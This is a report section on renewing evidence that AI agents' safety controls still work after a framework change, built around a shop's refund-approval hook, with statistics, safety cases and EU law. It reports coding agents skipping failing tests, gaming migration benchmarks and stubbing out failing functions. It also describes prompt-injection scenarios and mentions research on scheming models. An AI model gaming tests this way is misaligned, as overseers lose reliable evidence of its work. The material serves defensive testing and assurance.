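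The two agents will still phrase their apologies differently. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of cases after each change and checking for broken constraints, such as a weakened refusal, rather than for identical text. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) uses traces, records of each step in a run, to check whether the agent took the right action. For refunds, the most reliable record is outside both frameworks. The shop can connect each system to a stand-in payment service that logs every request it receives.

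The developers can also replace the model with a script that always requests `issue_refund` with an amount of 620. That way, nobody can mistake a refusal by the model for a working hook. The test must use the real framework, because it checks whether the framework still calls the hook.

If the results differ, the cause may be hard to find. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from lodash, a JavaScript library. In version 3, calling `_.sample()` with the number 3 returned three random items. Version 4 ignores the number and returns one item. The call still ran, but six tests failed in a chat plugin that used it, and the error messages did not mention lodash. The researchers' tool runs a failing test on both versions of a library, records every call to the library with its arguments and result, and looks for the first relevant call whose result differs. It then selects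 the matching part of the library's code changes. Across 100 such cases, the full changes had a median length of 115,866 lines. AI agents repaired more of the broken projects with this evidence than without it.

The tool starts from a failing test and compares two versions of one library. Function names would not match between two different frameworks, so the shop would have to compare points that both systems share, such as requests to the model and the payment company.

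Side-by-side runs can reveal controls that nobody listed, such as AutoGen's one-round default, but not faults that both systems share, so the shop needs the written guarantees too. It also has to record the old system's behaviour while that system still runs. After OpenAI shut down the Assistants API, nobody could run an agent built on it for comparison.

### Removing the control to test the test

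A test can pass because the control works or because the test never reaches it. To tell these apart, the developers can disconnect the refund hook in a test copy and send the scripted $620 request again. If the test still passes, it provides no evidence about the hook. This is a form of mutation testing, in which programmers introduce small faults, called mutants, and count how many make a test fail.

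Chawla and Koul (2026) applied this to agents in *Chronicle*. Their software records each model call, tool call and routing decision in a run. A developer can later replay some of these from the record and run the rest with new code. Chawla and Koul built six incidents and wrote a faulty tool and a guarded tool for each. In one incident, an agent used an order number as the refund amount.

They then made 192 mutants of the guarded tools. Tests that replayed the model's first reply but ran the tool for real detected 51 of them. Tests that replayed everything detected none, because the tool's code never ran. Of the 141 mutants that the first kind of test missed, 110 made no difference to the decision on the recorded input. For example, changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" has no effect on a refund far above the limit. The other 31 changed details such as a status label but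 still blocked the action.

None of the surviving mutants let the recorded unsafe action through, but the test was small and its conditions were favourable. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, guards and tests together and used simulated models. The surviving mutants also show why the shop should test $500 and $501 as well as $620.

*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes a system that uses AI agents to port ordinary software. During the port, the system improves its tests using mutants, which are versions of the code with deliberate errors. Removing the mutants lowered the system's score by about 10 points. Allowing only one round of repairs lowered it less, because agents can't repair a difference that no test exposes, however many rounds they have.

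### Repeating the probe in production

The live system may have different settings from the test copy, and either can change later. To check the live system, the shop could place a dummy $620 order on an account it owns and ask for a refund every night. The request should take the same route as a real customer's. The test passes if an approval request appears and no money moves. If the control has failed, the money goes back to the shop.

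*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial in which researchers gave the same tasks to several Claude models on two days. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on the first day but failed a test for safe encoding on the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change by the provider. With so few runs, the difference could also be ordinary variation in the model's output, but in either case one successful test before launch would not have been enough.

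Each day, the shop can also compare the payment company's list of refunds above $500 with its own approvals. This takes no model calls and covers real refunds that the nightly probe would miss, though it finds an unapproved refund only after the money has been sent.

### Controls that work only some of the time

The refund hook compares a number with 500, so it should give the same result every time. If a $620 refund goes through without approval even once, the guarantee has failed, and the developers don't need statistics to prove it. A blocked refund shows only that the control works on the route tested. The agent may have other routes to the payment tool, so the developers should run the test once on each.

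A guardrail that uses a model is different, since it may stop an attack on one attempt and miss it on the next. Suppose it misses a fraction p of attacks, and the developers run n independent trials. The chance that they see at least one miss is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the guardrail misses 2% of attacks, 150 trials have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98^150) of revealing at least one miss. With 20 trials the chance is only 33%, so a test that short would usually show no misses and make the guardrail seem safer than it is.

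The developers may run 300 trials and see no misses at all. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is then the value of p for which such a clean result would have a 5% chance:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a control has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.99%. For n trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one attack provide much less information than 300 different attacks.

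Teams often want to know whether the new guardrail is worse than the old one. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 100 trials per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. That estimate is reasonable if the team already knows the old guardrail's success rate well. If the team has to measure both guardrails, it needs about 215 trials of each to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, according to the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

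Bhardwaj also recommends a third verdict, "inconclusive", besides pass and fail. If the old guardrail stopped 19 of 20 attacks and the new one stopped 17, the difference could easily be chance, so the team should run more trials before deciding.

### When an attacker chooses the input

These formulas assume that future inputs resemble the test inputs, but an attacker looks for inputs that work and then reuses them. Suppose one wording in 10,000 always gets past the guardrail. A random sample of 300 wordings would miss it about 97% of the time, and the developers would then report an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. An attacker who found that wording would succeed on every attempt.

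Attackers can also keep trying. If a guardrail misses 1% of attempts at random, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, written for the testing company Promptfoo, Zang therefore advises teams to assume that an attacker can exploit any behaviour that fails even once in testing. Zang reports that one customer's agent resisted 94% of injection attacks with GPT-4o but only 71% after an upgrade to GPT-4.1. The post does not give the number of attacks, but a fall that large would be worth investigating even in a modest sample.

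A random sample is still useful for measuring accidental failures and for comparing two versions. For attacks, the shop also needs people or AI agents who actively search for a way through. If they find nothing, the shop knows only that this much effort wasn't enough, and it can't turn that into a failure rate. A fixed rule on the action itself is a better last defence, because rewording a request can't get a $620 refund past a $500 limit. An attacker could still ask for two refunds of $400, so the rule should limit the total paid to a customer as well as each payment.

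### What ordinary test suites catch

Many teams rely on their existing tests to judge whether an update is safe. *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?* (Hejderup and Gousios, 2021) examined 521 well-tested Java projects. In the median project, tests exercised 58% of the calls to libraries that the project used directly. The figure was about 20% when the count also included the libraries that those libraries depend on.

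They then created more than 1.1 million artificial updates with simple faults, using 262 of the projects. On average, the tests detected 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in indirect dependencies. The researchers put faults only in functions that the tests ran. The tests would probably have caught a smaller share of faults across all the dependencies' functions, because they never run many of them.

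A second tool, which traced how changed library code could affect a project without running it, detected 74% and 64%. It also wrongly flagged six of 22 real updates that the tests had correctly passed. Some of its misses involved code that a program finds and loads only at run time. It could miss changes that affect safety controls for the same reason, since frameworks often look up hooks at run time.

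AI can write additional tests, but they have mostly caught obvious breakage. *BreakGuard* (Raj, Baudry and Costa, 2026) asked three language models to write tests for every place where a Java project called a library. The best setup produced valid tests for only 31 of 89 real breaking updates and detected the break in 27 of those, or 30% of all the updates. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and each had only one attempt, so a current model would probably write many more valid tests.

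Better code would not necessarily solve the other problem. Across all the setups, 95% of the tests that detected a break did so because a class or method was missing. Only 25 of 3,566 checked that a value was correct. A test that only detects missing code would notice if an upgrade deleted the refund hook's class, but it might well miss a hook that still existed but no longer stopped anything.

### Migrations by AI coding agents

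If a team gives the whole migration to a coding agent, it is important to know what the agent did to the tests. In *Using Copilot Agent Mode to Automate Library Migration*, Almeida, Xavier and Valente (2025) had GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, update a database library in ten projects. In the median project, it converted every use of the library, but only 40% of the tests passed afterwards. In one project, the agent marked 18 of 19 failing tests to be skipped.

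*FreshBrew* (2025), a benchmark of Java migrations, guards against deleted tests by measuring how much of the code the remaining tests run. In an audit of 50 attempts, drops in this coverage of more than 5% always came from agents gaming the evaluation, but many cases of gaming caused smaller drops. The test for a refund limit might cover only a few lines, so deleting it could easily go unnoticed. It is safer to keep the tests of safety controls where the coding agent can't edit them.

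Newer models do much more of the migration work, but passing tests is still weak evidence that a migration is complete. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 20 migrations of real software, for 520 runs. It checked in turn whether the agent had really replaced the old technology, whether the result passed every fixed test, and whether six other AI agents, given an hour each, could find a difference.

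In 30 runs, the software passed every fixed test because the agent had not really migrated it. If a coding agent left the shop's old framework running behind a new interface, every refund test would pass, but the hook would still depend on code that no one maintains. In 252 runs, the agent completed the migration but broke something. Only 88 runs passed the first two checks, and the six agents found a difference in 60 of those.

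In seven of the tasks, agents had to replace one framework with another, mostly in web applications. They completed the replacement in 132 of 182 runs. Of those 132, 25 passed every fixed test and 14 survived the final search. Hong and colleagues explain that much of the behavior agents had to reproduce was never in the application's code, because the old framework provided it automatically. After one migration, an extra space in a request header sent an upload to a different handler than before. A guardrail attached only to the original handler would have missed the upload.

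This benchmark is stricter than many teams need, since one wrong result among thousands counts as failure. In *XStack* (2026), which covers machine-learning projects, an automatic grader accepted 58 of 140 first attempts, and judges who reviewed them rejected 28.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a migration checked by a strong test suite. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. One engineer supervised Claude while it converted about 535,000 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so the same suite could check both versions. On Linux, the suite contained about 60,000 tests with 1.4 million individual checks, all of which passed before the merge. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, Bun's owner, reports that nobody skipped or deleted tests and that he confirmed they were running.

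The new version still had 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. They appeared under conditions that the passing tests had not reproduced. In one, Claude had put a necessary function call inside `debug_assert!`, a Rust check that runs in debug builds but is silently left out of release builds, the version users receive. Python similarly skips `assert` statements in its optimised mode. If the shop's refund limit were in such a statement, it could work on every developer's computer but not in production. In another, a placeholder left in the code cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects.

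Nineteen regressions are few for a program of that size, and the team also fixed 128 older bugs in the new version. But Bun's developers had built up the suite over years to check that JavaScript programs behaved as before. An agent project may have a few dozen tests, mostly checking whether customers get a good answer. Like Han's 226 passing tests, they could all pass with a control missing.

Sumner also had to correct Claude. When he asked it to make the code compile, it replaced some functions that had errors with stubs, which are empty stand-ins. A stub for the refund check that always returned "approved" would compile too. His main defence was to have separate copies of Claude review each change, with instructions to assume the change was wrong. A team could give such a reviewer the list of guarantees and ask it to find a way around each one.

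### Choosing what to test first

A full comparison can be expensive. Bhardwaj gives the example of 50 scenarios with 100 trials each. At $5 to $15 per complex run on a leading model, one comparison costs $25,000 to $75,000. Repeating it for each of the 45 or more LangChain releases that Islam and colleagues counted in 2025 would cost over a million dollars.

Most checks can cost far less. The 7,605 trials in Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227, or about three cents each. Stopping as soon as the result was clear reduced the number of trials by 78%. Tests with a scripted model cost almost nothing, and Chawla and Koul ran all six of their incidents in under four milliseconds.

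The shop can also test a guardrail in two steps. A few scripted runs through the whole system show whether the framework still sends messages to the guardrail. The developers can then measure its miss rate by sending it hundreds of attacks directly, which takes one short model call per attack instead of a whole agent run.

A team can rank the remaining controls by how much harm losing each one would allow. The shop would test the approval step on every update, because a refund is hard to recover and an attacker could request many before anyone noticed. The card-number filter would come next. The shop could check the rule about polite wording in a weekly sample, since a rude reply does limited damage and customers will complain about it.

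After a migration, past test results are a less reliable guide to which tests a team can skip. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) uses records of earlier runs to choose a smaller set of tests, but warns that these records may not reflect how the agent behaves after a change of framework. A control that never failed on the old framework may fail on the new one because nobody connected it.

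The ranking should also account for which controls depend on others. Without the log, the daily comparison with the payment company's records would stop working, because the shop could not tell an approved refund from an unapproved one. The log should therefore not rank near the bottom, even though losing it harms no customer directly.

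## Renewing the evidence of safety after a framework change

A test result applies to the version tested. After the online shop replaces its framework, its developers need to know which old results still apply. Engineers who build railways, aircraft and nuclear plants have the same problem whenever they change a part. Many use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

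### A safety case for the refund agent

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, log or other record that establishes a fact, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, also include context, such as the assumptions behind the argument. They warn that engineers often leave these assumptions unwritten, so anyone who assesses a later change has to work out what they were.

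A short safety case for the shop could look like this:

| Part | Statement | Evidence | After a change of framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | No refund above $500 leaves without an employee's recorded approval | The lines below | Unsupported until the shop renews the lines that fail |
| Claim | The rule asks for approval of every amount above $500 | Tests of the shop's own module at $499, $500, $501 and $620 | Carries over if the module is the same |
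| Claim | The framework calls the rule before every refund and obeys the result | Scripted refund requests | Fails |
| Claim | If the rule crashes, no money leaves | A run with a deliberately broken rule | Fails |
| Claim | Only an employee can approve a refund | Tests of the login and the approval page | The login tests carry over, but the link from the page to the agent needs a new test |
| Assumption | The rule receives the amount that the payment company will pay | A comparison of the two records | Fails |
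| Assumption | The agent has no other route to the payment company | A list of the agent's tools and passwords | Needs a new check, since the framework may add tools |

A statement "fails" here when the old evidence no longer supports it, though it may still be true. The reasoning is still valid after the move. If every refund has to pass a correct rule, the rule receives the right amount, and a broken rule stops the payment, then the main claim holds on any framework. Most of the evidence the shop has to renew is about what the framework does.

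A safety case has to describe enough of the system that a framework change would require updating it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers modeled the system DeepMind's staff would use as eleven components, including an orchestrator (the role of an agent framework), a tool gateway and a human approver. DeepMind's evaluations tested only the language model. That scope may suit a claim about what a model is unable to do, but if the shop's safety case covered only the model, a new framework would change nothing in the case, and the shop would conclude that it had nothing to retest.

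### Tracing what a change affects

Change impact analysis identifies which parts of a safety case a change puts in doubt. Kelly and McDermid set out five steps for it and illustrate them with a nuclear reactor's control system that has to respond within 5 seconds. In the example, code analysis puts the slowest response at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in testing is 2.4 seconds. Engineers later discover a flaw in the analysis tool.

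First, they recognise that the flaw matters to the safety case. Second, they mark the analysis results as affected. Third, they identify the claims that relied on those results. The 2.7-second claim has lost its support, and the 5-second claim has lost some but still has the tests. Fourth, they decide whether to accept a weaker argument, postpone the repair, or rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. Last, they rebuild the argument from the top down. If the new analysis gave 2.9 seconds, they would change the 2.7-second claim to 2.9 seconds and keep the 5-second claim.

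With an agent, the first step of noticing the change may be the hardest, because a framework can change as part of a routine update. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) suggests keeping a map of everything an agent depends on and a list of minimum conditions for using the agent. Automated checks would test those conditions on a schedule and after relevant changes. The proposed map includes models, prompts, tools, files and permissions but does not list the framework separately, so the organization using the agent should add it, with the exact version.

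Once the shop notices the change, it must mark the affected lines. The framework is part of the context for the whole case, and under Kelly and McDermid's rules, a change in context casts doubt on every claim that depends on it. The first pass would therefore mark almost every line in the table. A person then removes the marks where the change is harmless. The developers might unmark the refund rule, for example, because its file is identical and uses no code from the framework. Kelly and McDermid advise recording the reason for each decision, since a mistaken "no impact" can hide further damage to the case.

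This caution creates extra work. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic literature review, reports that existing methods flag more elements than a change affects, and that companies still do the work by hand, which is expensive and error-prone. The methods can also miss affected elements. Kelly and McDermid point out that their diagrams do not record every link between pieces of evidence. One such link in the shop is that the daily comparison depends on the log.

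Engineers can repair a damaged argument by weakening the requirement, narrowing the conditions of use, or producing more evidence. Narrowing the conditions is quickest for the shop, which can turn off refunds above $500 in the new agent and have employees send them by hand until the approval step passes its tests. But the agent's log would contain no approval for those manual refunds, so the daily comparison would report every one as a violation unless the shop adjusted the comparison.

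A safety case can also be built to withstand some changes. Kelly and McDermid recommend safety margins. If the shop requires a guardrail to stop 98% of planted instructions and has good evidence that it stops 99.5%, the claim still holds if performance drops slightly on a new framework. They also recommend independent lines of evidence, so that if one is lost, another still supports the claim. For a yes-or-no rule such as the refund limit, independent evidence is more useful than a margin.

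### Approving components separately

In modular certification, an assessor approves a component against stated assumptions about its surroundings. When a company replaces another part of the system, it has to show that the assumptions still hold, but it doesn't have to assess the component again. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, describes a "safety element out of context", which a supplier develops without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car, and the carmaker checks them. Aviation has a related practice called incremental acceptance, in which the authorities accept a computing platform and the applications on it in separate steps.

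The shop could write a similar agreement for its refund module, guaranteeing that the module answers "needs approval" for any amount above $500. The guarantee would rest on the assumptions that the framework calls the module before each refund, passes it the final amount in dollars, follows its answer, and treats a missing answer as a refusal. After a framework change, the shop would have to recheck those four assumptions but not retest the module. Lee and colleagues likewise propose building safety cases from modules that a team can update independently, as long as each remains linked to the overall claim.

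However, this approach can miss dangers that arise only when components work together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reports that two updates to an agent's harness can each be safe alone but unsafe when both are active. The harness is the software around a model that determines what it can observe, remember and do. Suppose one update lets the shop's agent read documents that customers upload, and another lets it change the bank account that receives a refund. The developers test each update separately and find no problem. With both installed, instructions planted in a document could cause the agent to send a $400 refund, which is below the approval limit, to a different account. Even a shop with well-separated modules therefore needs some tests of the whole system after every update.

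### What engineering standards ask

Established standards require a company to show that reused software is safe in each new setting. They don't apply to an online shop, but they indicate what careful industries consider reasonable.

IEC 62304, a standard for software in medical devices, uses the term "software of unknown provenance" for ready-made software that wasn't developed for the device, or for older software without adequate development records. An open-source agent framework would fall into this category if a manufacturer built it into a device. If a failure could contribute to an injury, the manufacturer has to specify what it needs the software to do and review the supplier's published list of known faults. It must also record the version and analyse changes for new hazards. The maintenance plan has to cover upgrades, patches and obsolescence, so the manufacturer needs a procedure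 for loss of support before a component reaches that point.

ISO 26262 lets carmakers reuse an existing software component if they qualify it. To qualify it, they must specify the component's requirements, known faults and behaviour on failure, then show that it meets the requirements in both normal and faulty conditions. The qualification is valid only while the component's implementation stays unchanged. Under a strict reading, even a small patch to a qualified framework would require the carmaker to review the qualification.

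DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has a section on previously developed software. A company that modifies such software has to analyse the effects and verify the affected parts again. The section also covers unchanged code whose surroundings change, for instance when the company installs it in another aircraft, runs it on a different processor or connects it to different software. The last case is closest to the shop's, where an old refund module runs on a new framework.

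In *Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse*, Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid similarly propose extending the safety case from one use of an application to another by analysing the differences between the two uses. They consider reuse harder to justify for software than for traditional engineering parts because of the complex interactions in a typical software system.

### Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the previous model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that physically prevent an unsafe operation. AECL relied more on software in the Therac-25 and chose not to duplicate all of that hardware.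 It also reused some software routines from earlier machines.

The Therac-20 had the same software error that contributed to the deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks prevented injuries. Its safety record had therefore depended partly on hardware that the newer Therac-25 lacked. AECL recognised the related problems in the Therac-20 only after the Therac-25 accidents. Leveson and Turner write that safety "is a quality of the system in which the software is used". If the shop's old agent never sent a wrong refund, a pause or limit in the old framework may likewise have been the reason.

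AECL's 1983 safety analysis could not have revealed this because it left out programming errors. A safety case can omit the part that later fails and still contain very precise numbers. AECL's analysis gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for "Computer selects wrong energy", without any justification.

The investigation does not support blaming the accidents on reuse alone. Leveson and Turner stress that most accidents have several causes, and they had to infer much about AECL's development process from letters and other documents. They also write that in many cases, rewriting old software with a clean and simple design may be safer than keeping it as it is.

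Companies can also wrongly assume that a backup is independent. *The Therac-25*, a later article by Leveson, observes that where hardware backups remain, software often controls them. The shop would have the same weakness if it added a payment limit outside the framework but let the framework set the amount.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on June 4, 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces this to the units that measured the rocket's position and movement, whose software was almost the same as on Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large. The software treated this as a fault and shut the unit down.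 The backup unit, which ran the same software, had failed a fraction of a second earlier.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to save computing capacity, believing that these values had physical limits or a large margin of safety. This belief was wrong for horizontal velocity, and the source code did not record the reasoning behind it. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit with it. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault.

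The shop could make a similar mistake with a unit of currency. Suppose its old tool counted in cents, so the refund rule had a limit of 50,000, or $500. If the developers define the new tool in dollars, the rule receives a $620 refund as 620 and lets it through. The unchanged module still passes all its own tests, but its assumption about the input is now false. The Board recommended identifying such implicit assumptions and giving the documents that justify them "the same attention as code".

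Keeping the software unchanged contributed to the failure. The function that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, and the Board presumed that the engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The Board also questioned the rule that a unit should shut down after any software error, since a rocket can't fly without guidance. It recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates. Whether a control should fail closed depends on what happens when the system stops. A refund agent, unlike a rocket in flight, can stop safely.

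### Safety cases for AI systems that keep changing

AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases, but they change their systems much more often than rocket designers do. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable product and managed changes. Prompts, tools and models may change too quickly for anyone to update the argument by hand. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) therefore describes a safety case as an ongoing process instead of a one-time certification. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those used in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

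Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for systems under continual modification, and explicitly include updates to the scaffolding, the software around the model. The main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". To support it, a team shows that it followed its change procedure, that the new version did not perform significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that its live safety measurements stayed within limits set beforehand. The team also records who approved the revised case.

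A team could pass the comparison with the old version by running too few tests to detect a decline. Lee and colleagues suggest a stricter standard for comparing an AI system with the process it replaces, and that standard would work better here too. The team decides in advance how large a decline it would accept, then shows with a stated level of confidence that the real decline is smaller.

Some recent work also specifies which changes should trigger a review. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, warns that a safety claim can lapse "without an obvious failure". Its list of relevant changes includes middleware and dependency updates, changes to tools and permissions, and newly discovered hazards. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework for its own models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases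 Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. At least every six months, it also considers whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

These triggers mostly concern changes to the system. A framework that loses its maintainers may not change, so a team relying on these triggers might not review its safety case until someone reports a vulnerability. A fixed review deadline, like OpenAI's six months, would help. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case also recommend that a case include its period of validity and the observed behaviour that would invalidate it.

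*Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) sets the goal of automatically showing, after every change, which claims are affected, which evidence a team can reuse and which evidence it has to produce again. Current tools do not yet do this. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that existing proposals do not specify what evidence an open-ended agent's safety case should contain. Nobody appears to have published a safety case that a team renewed after replacing an agent framework.

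### Should every framework change reopen the whole case?

The argument for full reassessment is that it is hard to know in advance what a change will affect. Impact analysis can follow only recorded connections, and it would not easily have found AutoGen's one-round default or the limit on Ariane's velocity value. A single faulty change can also do great damage. The review of DeepMind's case cites Knight Capital, a trading firm whose erroneous software release in 2012 sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. The example does not show that a full reassessment would have caught the error.

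The main objection to reassessing safety after every release is the time it takes. The six reviewers of DeepMind's case spent about four person-months on it. The refund agent's case is far smaller, but even two days of work per release would add up quickly on a framework updated as often as LangChain. To avoid that work, a team might skip updates, including those that fix security flaws. Leveson and Turner warn that overly strict standards can inhibit progress. A rule that requires evidence for upgrading but not for staying put makes an ageing framework look like the safe choice and gives teams an incentive to keep it, though there seems to be no study of whether such rules delay upgrades of agent frameworks.

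Several recent proposals favour a middle course. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that the effort put into renewing evidence should scale with the risk, since gathering evidence takes time and money. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests rerunning automated checks for claims that are easy to verify and reserving manual review for complex or high-impact ones. The US Food and Drug Administration has guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which the maker of an AI-enabled medical device describes in advance the changes it plans to make and how it will check them.

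For the shop, a sensible policy would depend on the event:

| Event | What the shop renews |
|---|---|
| The maintainers release a patch | The scripted refund requests, on the whole system |
| The maintainers change hooks, defaults or approval steps | Every claim about the framework, and the assumptions |
| The shop adds a tool | The check for other routes to the payment company, and tests with the existing tools |
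| The shop replaces the framework | The whole case |
| The framework loses its maintainers | The plan for fixing security flaws, with a date for the next review |

A full reassessment makes sense when the shop replaces its framework, because most of the lines fail anyway and reviewing the rest adds little work. A full reassessment for every patch would probably do more harm than good. If a security patch is urgent, the shop can install it before finishing its tests and turn off large refunds until they are done. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* applies the same principle to coding agents, whose permission to merge or release code would depend on the current evidence and the consequences of a mistake.

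## What the law requires when a component is replaced or loses support

The main EU laws on AI and software security do not mention agent frameworks, but they do regulate some of the products built on them. Whether a company breaks the law by losing a safety control depends on what the agent does, who supplies it and when. Many of the relevant EU duties have not started yet:

| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
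|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| December 9, 2026 | New product liability rules cover software released after this date |
| December 2, 2027 | The AI Act's requirements cover high-risk uses such as hiring |
| December 11, 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin |
| August 2, 2028 | The AI Act's requirements cover high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

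The two AI Act dates come from the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27. Without it, according to the National Law Review, the requirements for hiring and similar uses would have applied from August 2, 2026.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, logging, accuracy and cybersecurity. Before releasing such a system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements.

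A substantial modification is a later change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with these requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system counts as new, so it needs a new assessment, though the provider may not have to repeat all of the earlier work. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the EU's general guide to product rules lets companies reuse tests and documents for anything the change did not affect.

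Replacing an agent framework could qualify. Recital 128, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the act's binding articles, lists a "change of operating system or software architecture" among changes that may affect compliance. A new framework arguably changes the architecture, since it runs the agent's loop and calls the controls. But if the system meets every requirement exactly as before, the change does not fit the binding definition.

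If the original assessment names the future framework and the tests it must pass, the provider has a good argument that the change was foreseen. But even a foreseen change does not excuse the loss of a safety control, because the system must have effective human oversight either way.

A provider that substantially modifies its own system remains the provider. Under Article 25, a customer or other company that makes such a modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate, for example by supplying technical information. The act also requires component suppliers to agree with the provider on such help, but it exempts most free and open-source components, so the framework's maintainers usually don't have this duty.

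### The refund agent and a hiring agent

Suppose the online shop sells to customers in the EU. Sending refunds is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the shop could lose its $500 approval step without breaking the act or needing a conformity assessment. But since August 2, 2026, the act has required chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If a hook in the old framework added that notice, losing the hook could break the act. The card-number filter may matter under the EU's data protection law, which has required appropriate security for personal data since 2018.

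By contrast, the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as high-risk. Suppose a vendor sells an agent that ranks job applicants and writes rejection letters. One hook holds each letter until a recruiter approves it, and another logs the ranking and the recruiter's decision. After the vendor moves the agent to a new framework, the rankings are as accurate as before, but the agent sends rejections without waiting for a recruiter's approval and logs only the letters.

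From December 2, 2027, the act will require the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, including by disregarding or reversing its output and by stopping it. The system must also automatically log events that help identify risks and substantial modifications. Employers must assign the oversight to competent people and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If the vendor relied on the two hooks to meet its requirements, losing them would probably put it in breach. The move would then also be a substantial modification, unless the vendor had planned for it.

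Providers of hiring systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so there may be nobody outside the company who notices the missing approval step. A provider that doesn't know about it could conclude that nothing relevant has changed and skip the new assessment.

CERRE discusses a retailer that starts using its applicant-screening system to evaluate existing staff for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos. CERRE thinks these changes would probably be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. It is less certain about cases where the retailer adjusts the scoring weights or the vendor replaces the underlying model.

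Splitting the work among several agents may not avoid the rules either. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines extend the high-risk category to linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

The law may also encourage vendors to keep abandoned frameworks, because replacing one could end a system's exemption from the high-risk requirements. A hiring system for private employers that is on the market before December 2, 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, which the act equates with a substantial modification. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the omnibus clarified which systems qualify for this exemption, but the clarification did not remove the incentive to keep old frameworks.

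For systems that have to comply, a framework's loss of support is probably not a substantial modification, because the system has not changed. The provider still has to monitor the system and keep it secure.

### Which agents the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", which include software that a company supplies commercially in the EU. The Act probably doesn't cover the shop's agent if the shop built the agent for its own website. According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), standalone software offered as an online service is not itself a covered product.

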